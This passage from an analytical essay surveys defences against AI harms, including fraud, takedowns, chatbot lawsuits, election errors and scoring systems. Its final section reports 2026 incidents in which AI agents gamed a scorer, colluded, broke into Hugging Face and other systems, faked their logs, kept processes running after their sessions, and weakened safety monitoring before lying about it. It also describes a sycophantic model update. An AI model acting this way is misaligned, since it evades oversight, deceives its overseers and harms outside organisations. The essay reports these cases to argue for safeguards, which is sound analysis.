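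Reimbursement could also make some customers less careful. The British rule lets banks deduct up to £100 from a reimbursement and refuse claims from customers who were grossly negligent, with exceptions for vulnerable people. That seems a fair balance, because a good voice clone can fool a careful person.

### Blocking calls and texts

Phone companies can stop some fraud before it reaches anyone by blocking calls from abroad that display a false domestic number and texts that falsely name a bank as the sender. In March 2022, Singapore set up a registry of organisations allowed to show a name as the sender of a text. Its regulator reported that text scams fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022.

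Total fraud did not fall with them. Singapore's police recorded losses of about S$1.1 billion in 2024, a record at the time, as criminals used messaging apps, social media and other channels that the registry doesn't cover. Australia had better results with a broader effort, in which a national centre coordinated banks, phone companies and online platforms. Reported scam losses there fell by about 26% in 2024, to A$2.03 billion. Australia introduced several measures at once, so the effect of each is unknown, but the comparison suggests that acting on several channels together works better.

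None of these figures separates AI fraud from other fraud, but that matters less here because blocking a call or delaying a payment stops an impostor in the same way whether the impostor is human or AI-generated.

### Removing sexual images

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of a real person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty and can seek financial penalties.

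The removal duty is less than seven months old, so it is too new to judge. The most useful evidence will be how many valid requests sites meet within 48 hours and how often the same image reappears elsewhere. A count of removals would be weak evidence on its own, because it would rise if the law worked better or if people made more images.

*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell) gives this kind of removal as an example of reducing harm after misuse has happened. Its main weakness is timing, since a teenager's classmates can all see and save a picture well within 48 hours. The victim also has to find each image and request its removal, and the law does not cover email or give much leverage over foreign sites that ignore US regulators. Sites that already check uploads against hashes of known images can act sooner. The free service StopNCII lets adults create a hash on their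 own device without sending the picture to anyone, but it works only with platforms that have joined.

People could also abuse the removal process by filing false requests, for example to suppress a news photograph. A site that removes a lawful image in good faith faces no liability under the Act, but one that leaves an unlawful image up may face a penalty, so sites have a reason to delete first and check later. Letting the person who posted the image appeal would reduce this risk without slowing removal.

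### Banning the tools

The European Union has also targeted the tools by banning "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, such a ban is closer to a restriction on AI systems than to adaptation, because it mostly limits how a capability spreads. Like other such restrictions, it is weak against people who run an open-weight image generator at home. But those people are a minority, and many users of nudification apps want something that works in a few clicks. A ban gives app stores, payment firms and hosting sites a clear legal reason to cut off such services. Regulators could sensibly start with the tools that AI Forensics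 found on Hugging Face.

### What watermarks and labels can do

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an image generator adds to its images so that software can recognise them later. A provenance label is a signed record attached to a file that shows which camera or program made the file and how people have edited it since. Both depend on the maker's cooperation. Someone running an open-weight generator can switch off the watermark or use a model that never had one. A screenshot usually doesn't include the original picture's provenance label, and many websites remove the label when a user uploads a picture.

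The absence of a mark therefore shows nothing, and watermarks on AI-designed proteins have the same problem. A mark also does little to help victims of fake sexual images, who are harmed even if nobody believes the images are real. At best, it could help investigators trace an image to the service that produced it.

Labels are more useful for proving that something is real, because honest makers have a reason to cooperate. A news agency can sign its photographs and a bank its messages. Bernardi and colleagues mention the "liar's dividend", in which a public figure dismisses genuine evidence as an AI fake. A signed recording from a known camera would be harder to dismiss, though many whistleblowers would not want a label that could identify them.

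### Is resilience the most neglected defence?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. If they are right, hospitals, banks and courts have some time to adapt and should use it.

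The measures above give a lot of support to the view of Bernardi and colleagues. They argue that controls on AI systems become less practical as training gets cheaper and more people can build capable models, and that such controls also block good uses. For example, a filter that refuses questions about software flaws hinders the people who fix them, while a patch only hinders attackers. Anderljung and Hazell also prefer measures taken after the point of misuse when these are good enough, because they are usually more targeted.

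It is harder to show that resilience is the *most* neglected defence. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, but an equivalent figure for AI would be difficult to calculate, because banks' fraud departments and software maintenance count as resilience and hardly anyone budgets for them as AI safety. Some of this work, such as bank security, already gets a great deal of money, so it is much less neglected than open-source software, whose volunteer maintainers often get none.

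One objection is that some attacks cause harm too quickly or too permanently to repair. Bernardi and colleagues partly agree, noting that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage could be permanent. A bank can return stolen money, but nobody can undo an epidemic or take back a picture that thousands of strangers have saved. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restricting an AI capability is most justified when the possible harm is especially large, when other defences work poorly alone, or when the restriction can be narrow enough to spare legitimate users. Help with biological weapons meets at least the first two conditions. Voice cloning meets neither, since call-backs and payment checks can stop much of the fraud and the tools are already widely available.

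The other objection is that it's unfair, because the work and expense of the defences often fall on people who didn't create the risk. Stenberg has to sort through Claude's mistakes, though he didn't build it. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many were arriving from all sources. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself has to search for the copies and file requests to have them removed, and a small shop has to pay for better security.

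This is a good reason to keep the defences but change who pays for them. Britain's reimbursement rule, for example, charges the receiving bank as well as the sending one. AI companies currently decide for themselves how much to contribute. Anthropic offers free scans to important open-source projects and six months of free access to its Claude Ultra plan to eligible maintainers. This helps, but Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed by reports, and the free scans produce more of them. Governments could require companies whose models find large numbers of flaws to pay for checking each report and to contribute to a fund for the maintainers who have to fix the flaws.

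## How can unintended harms from products in use be found and corrected?

Patches and call-back checks protect people against deliberate misuse, but many harms from AI products are unintended. A chatbot can feed a user's delusion or give a voter the wrong deadline, and hiring software can turn away good applicants. These harms should be easier to correct than misuse because nobody is trying to get around the fix, but the usual difficulty is noticing them. The person harmed may not know that an AI system was at fault, and the company may see only that people keep using its product.

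### Chatbots and users in distress

The best-known figures on distressed users come from a provider, OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, with some overlap.

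The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so some users of a product this popular would have such conversations even if it had no effect on them. Small detection errors could also change the estimates a lot. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and if its detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, two thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The detector must also miss some people who hide their distress.

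To learn whether a chatbot causes distress, researchers would have to compare similar users who had different versions of it. A company that releases an update gradually could check whether signs of distress rise or fall among the users who get it first, compared with those who don't have it yet. If the company published that comparison, outsiders would learn much more from it than from another estimate of how many users are in distress.

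OpenAI has instead measured how its models reply. It updated GPT-5 in October 2025 with the help of more than 170 clinicians, and estimates that unsatisfactory replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm fell by 65%. Clinicians who compared the two models on difficult cases found 52% fewer bad replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

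OpenAI's automated grader gave the updated model 92% and the previous GPT-5 27% on more than 1,000 conversations involving psychosis or mania. OpenAI had picked conversations that models tend to handle badly, so the 27% is weak evidence of how the earlier model handled ordinary use. But the company added mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests only with this update, so it had released the earlier model without routinely checking for them.

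Long conversations are another weak point. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can break down in them and that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. It has since reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. That is an improvement, but a lonely user may talk to a chatbot for hours every day, so even with a small failure rate, the safeguards could fail repeatedly.

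### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son to kill himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company replied that he had shown risk factors for several years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither point settles the case, because people already at risk are the easiest to harm, and one dangerous reply can do harm despite many good ones. But the family has to persuade a court that the chatbot contributed to his death, which is hard to prove in any single case.

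Seven more suits followed in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, alleging wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence, according to Fortune (2025). Early in 2026 a San Francisco court brought the growing number of cases together so that the parties could share evidence and argue common legal questions once. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12 cases originally, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), though the increase may reflect publicity as much as new harm.

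The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the court has not yet decided whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. If it can, the argument will depend partly on whether a safer design was feasible, and how quickly OpenAI cut bad replies suggests that one was.

Several cases against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google will not produce such a ruling, because the companies settled with the families in January 2026 (Fortune (2026)). A settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a trial, but it sets no precedent for other companies.

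On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states also filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, with many claims similar to those Meta had settled in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). States can usually ask for changes to a product under consumer protection law without proving that it caused a particular death, so their suits may lead to corrections sooner than the families' suits.

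The claims extend beyond mental health. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A filter for signs of despair would probably have missed that conversation.

### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a good example of how a company can find and correct a fault. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of it on 2 May.

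OpenAI had released the update on 25 April. Among other changes, it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward agreement, so the new model praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

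Users noticed the flattery within days and posted examples online. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the flattery immediately. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could correct the problem quickly because the old model was still available and every user used the model through OpenAI's computers.

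The trial failed to detect the fault because it measured whether users liked the model, and they did. That same preference had caused the fault. OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. Any provider could make both changes at little cost during a pause.

The rollback also corrected less than it seemed to. It returned users to an earlier GPT-4o, which plaintiffs in the November lawsuits also describe as dangerously flattering, and Adam Raine had died two weeks before the faulty update came out. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. A product may harm some of the people most attached to it, so a provider can't rely on its customers to ask for a safer version.

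### Wrong answers to voters

Wrong information is easier to detect than psychological harm because someone can check it. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The nonprofit's researchers took questions on 63 close races word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

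In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The second figure matters more, since a wrong detail about the history of postal voting doesn't stop anyone from voting. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

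Earlier in the year, Anthropic had tested two Claude models and found that they searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. The company took this as a sign that users were getting current information. The October results suggest that search frequency was the wrong measure, since a model can search and still rely on an old page or misread a new one.

Other tests have produced very different error rates. For Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, experts rated answers in early 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study, and *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes another.

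| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof News, early 2024 | Most testers judged the answer inaccurate | About half |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
| Study described by Nix, September 2026 | Voting answer incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Wrong or outdated fact about how to vote | 13.9% |

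The tests used different questions, models and definitions, so the table doesn't show that chatbots became more accurate between May and October. States United's *AI and Elections* is better evidence of progress. It found that ChatGPT and Google AI were becoming more accurate but still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers.

A single test goes out of date as soon as a company changes its model or a state changes its rules. Metaxa and Engler (2026) therefore call for continuous monitoring in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*. Testers could concentrate on places where old information is most likely to be wrong. ISD, a research group that studies online extremism and disinformation, chose ten states for testing partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change.

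Monitoring helps only if companies act on the results. In 2024, the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch reported chatbot errors about two state elections held on 1 September, then tested the chatbots again for a third election three weeks later. Only Microsoft's chatbot had changed its answers.

The simplest correction is to give voters information from an official source. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a plan to show details from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects voting information, when Americans ask where or how to vote. Refusing to answer is a cruder correction and can be unfair. In the October test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

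None of these corrections requires a new frontier model, but they have to be made before polling day, because a voter who misses a deadline can't be given another chance to vote in that election.

### Scores that decide about people

Some of the most damaging automated systems are much older and smaller than chatbots. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and its staff checked the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the staff were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for disputing the score.

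Many of the suspected families had made small mistakes or none, yet officials demanded the whole benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. Some families lost their homes. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, journalists exposed more cases from 2018, and in December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the following month. It promised each affected parent at least €30,000, but many waited years for a full settlement.

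The software was only part of the cause. Officials applied the repayment rules so harshly that some innocent families would have gone into debt even if the model had been fair. But the model systematically selected people for suspicion, and it was more likely to select foreign citizens. It ran for years before outsiders could see the pattern, because each family knew only its own case.

Job applicants have the same problem. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that more than 100 employers using software from the company Workday rejected him, once less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night. He sued Workday in 2023. The company denies discriminating and says that employers make the hiring decisions.

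In 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley argue that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, so that the law could apply to Workday as well as its customers. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim, without deciding whether the software discriminated. Workday had told the court that its customers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

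Checking for discrimination takes more data than a typical employer has. Suppose software passes 20% of younger applicants and 14% of older ones. With 100 applicants in each group, the margin of error on that six-point gap is about ten points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 in each group, the margin is about two points, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. A supplier that serves thousands of employers can run this check even when no single customer can, which is a good reason to make suppliers share responsibility.

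### From a complaint to a correction

A similar cycle of correction would work for all these products, although the details differ.

| Step | Chatbots and distress | Voting information | Benefit and hiring scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in the place of use | Hold long conversations, reviewed by clinicians | Ask voters' own questions, by state and language | Compare results for different groups of real applicants |
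| Monitor | Compare users before and after an update | Repeat the test when rules or models change | Track appeals and how many succeed |
| Report incidents | Tell a health regulator about serious cases | Tell election officials about false instructions | Tell an equality body about unexplained gaps |
| Restrict or roll back | Restore an earlier model, limit use by minors | Show official information instead | Suspend the score and review past decisions |
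| Compensate | Pay for injury or death | Seldom possible after the vote | Repay money, reopen the application |

Reporting is the step that most often fails. Existing collections, such as the AI Incident Database, depend heavily on news stories, so they miss harms that no journalist hears about. These include harms that happen in private conversations, end in confidential settlements, or come from rejections that the applicant never connects with software. The collections also don't record how often people use each product, so a popular and fairly safe chatbot can have more entries than a dangerous one with few users. The total may rise just because reporters have become more interested.

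Near misses are especially hard to find. If a parent stops a teenager from following a chatbot's advice, there is no injury and usually no news story, although the fault is the same. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they reveal faults before anyone dies. Qiao and colleagues list reviews after incidents and the exchange of risk information across borders among the weak points in national systems. A chatbot available in a hundred countries could therefore repeat a fault that one country's regulator had already investigated.

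Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting, in which a public body collects reports of harm after a product's release, as medicines regulators do. They point out that existing regulators could often act on the reports without new powers over AI. This would be one of the cheaper measures to introduce during a pause. To be useful, the reporting system should accept reports from the public as well as companies, and require companies to reply. The incident rules in California's and New York's new frontier AI laws mainly concern catastrophic risks, so they don't fill this gap.

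### Which duties already exist

The European Union's AI Act has the most complete set of duties for scoring systems. It classes many systems used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits as "high-risk". Makers of these systems will have to assess risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, monitor the systems after sale and report serious incidents. Organisations that use the systems will have to monitor their performance and suspend use if a serious risk appears.

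These rules were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities get extra time for their older systems. During a pause, companies might leave old products unchanged for years, and the exemption would then protect the systems that most need checking, so legislators should set an end date for the exemption.

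The EU's revised product liability directive takes effect sooner, on 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to show only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. A maker can also be liable for a defect introduced by an update, or for failing to provide a security update.

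That would help a family like the Raines more than someone like Mobley, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. It also applies only to products put on the market after 9 December, so a chatbot already on sale by then stays under the old rules until its maker substantially modifies it. Lawyers will probably argue over which updates count.

Some US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required these chatbots to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, adds protections for minors and lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, it will also require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts will be useful mainly if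 the state can compare them with the number of users and check what happened after the referrals, but the law does not require either step.

Both laws apply whether the underlying model is new or old, so they suit this problem better than a compute threshold does. Their weakness is how they define a companion. Many people confide in general assistants or customer-service bots, and California's law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service.

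### Harms that come from adoption itself

An AI system can cause harm even when it has no fault and does exactly what its buyer wants, for example by putting someone out of work or weakening people's skills.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the largest US payroll company to look for effects on employment, comparing workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In the version published in August 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for firm-wide changes. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them.

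This is strong evidence of a change in who gets hired, but weaker evidence that AI caused all of it. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates made new staff harder to justify. Adjusting for each firm removes some of these influences but can't remove a general decline in demand for junior programmers. The study measures relative employment in particular jobs, so the 13% figure doesn't mean that AI put 13% of young workers out of work.

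*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of how chatbots affect skills. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or only books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower in an exam without AI than pupils who had only books and notes. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the loss in the exam.

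The trial showed that a product's design can prevent much of the damage, but it covered one school and a few lessons, so it can't show the effects of years of use. A company looking only at practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were teaching well, so schools should test pupils without the tool before deciding that it works.

A pause on training would leave most of this in place. The trial used GPT-4, the model that the 2023 letter proposed as its upper limit. Employers could also keep buying tools built on existing models, and many have barely started to reorganise their work around them. A pause could delay the replacement of workers whose jobs need abilities that current models lack, but it would do little for graduates whose first jobs consist of tasks that these models already perform.

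## How can AI agents already at work be kept from causing damage?

An AI agent can do harm directly because it acts without waiting for anyone to read its output, whereas a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline does harm only if the voter relies on the answer. A small company might, for example, use an agent to read its accounts inbox, match each invoice to an order and pay the supplier.

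An agent that pays suppliers needs credentials, the passwords and access keys that let it into the email and banking systems. It could misuse any access those credentials give it. It also works quickly, so if it misreads a currency it could overpay fifty suppliers before anyone checks the bank account. Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. If several agents share a job, one can rely on another's wrong figure.

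Some agent failures in 2026 were harder to explain as mistakes, because the agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to access.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws by running tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done.

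The attack grew out of attempts to cheat. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires, so many agents had been given an impossible task. They looked for a general way to fool the software that scored them. Within hours they could produce the correct answer codes, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, probably so that they could get past this check, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check.

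More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for several hours joined the attack. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but also expressed a general inclination to help other agents. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. The investigation did not cover whether that training caused the behaviour.

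Other parts of the account are uncertain. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that took time to catch, and METR can't rule out that they gave a misleading picture. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to events up to 13 July, which excluded the attacking agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

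About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. OpenAI had switched off Sol's cybersecurity classifiers for the test. METR thinks these classifiers would probably have blocked many of the attack's actions.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in November 2026. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

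On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News.

Anthropic's models have caused similar trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces the four break-ins by Claude models to a configuration error that connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting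 incident*, 2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

All these agents ran on existing models, some of which were still in internal testing. If a pause had begun before OpenAI trained its research model, it might have prevented most of the July attack. But a training pause that began now would not stop companies from running the same kinds of test with the models they already have.

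### Ordinary precautions

Companies already know how to limit the damage that a careless or dishonest employee can do, and most of the same measures work for agents. The table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Measure | Example | Failure it addresses | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | It can read the accounts inbox but not staff files | A mistake or a trick email affects systems unrelated to the job | The agent gets stuck when a job needs something unforeseen |
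| Separate credentials | It has its own login, which expires each day | The agent can do everything its owner can, and nobody can tell which of them acted | More accounts to set up and renew |
| Human approval for irreversible acts | A person confirms any payment to a new account | A mistake that nobody can undo | Delay, and staff who approve without reading |
| Spending and time limits | It can spend $5,000 a day and work for an hour on each job | The agent repeats an error or keeps trying after it should give up | Large but legitimate jobs stop halfway |
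| Complete logs | The company records every action | Nobody notices the harm or can reconstruct it | Storage, loss of privacy and time spent reading |
| A way to stop the agent | One switch cancels its login and pending payments | Harm continues after someone notices it | Half-finished work for people to sort out |
| A named responsible person | The head of accounts answers for it | Everyone assumes that somebody else is watching | That person's time, and slower adoption |

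The limits need to be built into the software, because an agent may not follow a written rule. ExploitGym instructed agents to use only one specified flaw, and many agents tried hard to get around that rule. Technical barriers can fail too, as Anthropic's configuration error shows. Before giving an agent real work, somebody should try to reach forbidden systems from inside the agent's environment.

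Separate credentials protect the company that issues them, but an agent may find credentials that belong to others. One of the OpenAI agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. So even organisations that have never used an agent have a reason to replace old passwords and keys regularly.

Human approval works best when few actions need it. If the invoice agent takes 400 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, checking them all would take an employee more than three hours a day, and that person would soon start clicking "yes" automatically. If only the ten payments to new accounts need approval, checking takes five minutes. The spending limit of $5,000 a day caps losses from the unchecked actions, so an error that goes unnoticed over a weekend could cost at most $10,000.

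The agent must not be able to edit its own log. Agents successfully faked part of the record of their actions in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts METR studied. These fakes were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR might have missed better ones. Logs also help only if someone searches them properly. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January 2026 break-in that the company found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An invoice agent produces far fewer records, so a weekly check of a random sample and every unusual payment might be enough.

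An agent can be hard to stop completely. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped on 12 July when their runs ended, and METR doesn't know why. Some had set up programs to keep sending information to the others after their own runs ended. An effective off switch therefore has to stop the agent, cancel its credentials and shut down anything it started. Staff should practise using the switch, so that a hospital or bank, for example, knows how to carry on without the agent.

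Large developers use versions of several of these measures internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitoring after the event, isolated environments, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block dangerous actions. Monitoring after the event reduces an agent's usefulness the least because the agent never has to wait, but it can't prevent the first harmful act. That may be acceptable if the agent makes a mistaken payment that a bank can reverse, but not if it deletes a company's only copy of its records.

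### Why teams of agents can be less safe

There is experimental evidence that something like naming a responsible person also matters among agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams, using five Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to decide which mattered more.

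In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts for eight programmer agents, which could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

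A second task was to build a news recommender that would attract many readers without promoting misinformation. Teams did worse here too, but the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team safe at one job will be safe at another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software as a whole or discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage was about 24 points, but it fell to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for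 whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the agents' behaviour. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

The researchers then tried other ways of organising the team. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, averaged across the models.

| Arrangement | Change in share of sepsis cases caught |
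|---|---|
| A group chat for the whole team | +12.5 points, not statistically significant |
| A safety document that the manager writes before dividing the work | +15.2 points |
| A safety lead, one programmer with authority to fix any part | +26.4 points |
| Both the document and the lead | +31.8 points |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Combining the document with the lead worked most reliably in both tasks, though with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap on the news task. In another experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals in response to ten requests, ranging from reducing factory waste to evading sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single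 agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks forced a choice between safety and cost. Software that caught more sepsis cases also treated more healthy people, so a hospital wouldn't necessarily prefer the software with the higher score. Still, any company with a team of agents can afford to try appointing a safety lead.

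A lead with authority to change everything conflicts with the advice to keep permissions narrow. The July attack shows the danger, because one agent on the message board became a powerful organiser and assigned work to hundreds of others. A safer version would let the lead inspect and change everything within the project but nothing outside it, and would require it to tell the responsible person about any harm it can't fix.

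### Letting outsiders look inside

Outside experts used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident in July, which arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. In September, Amodei, who cites the incident as a reason for pacing AI development, committed Anthropic to this arrangement.

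Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff now work at the company with employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

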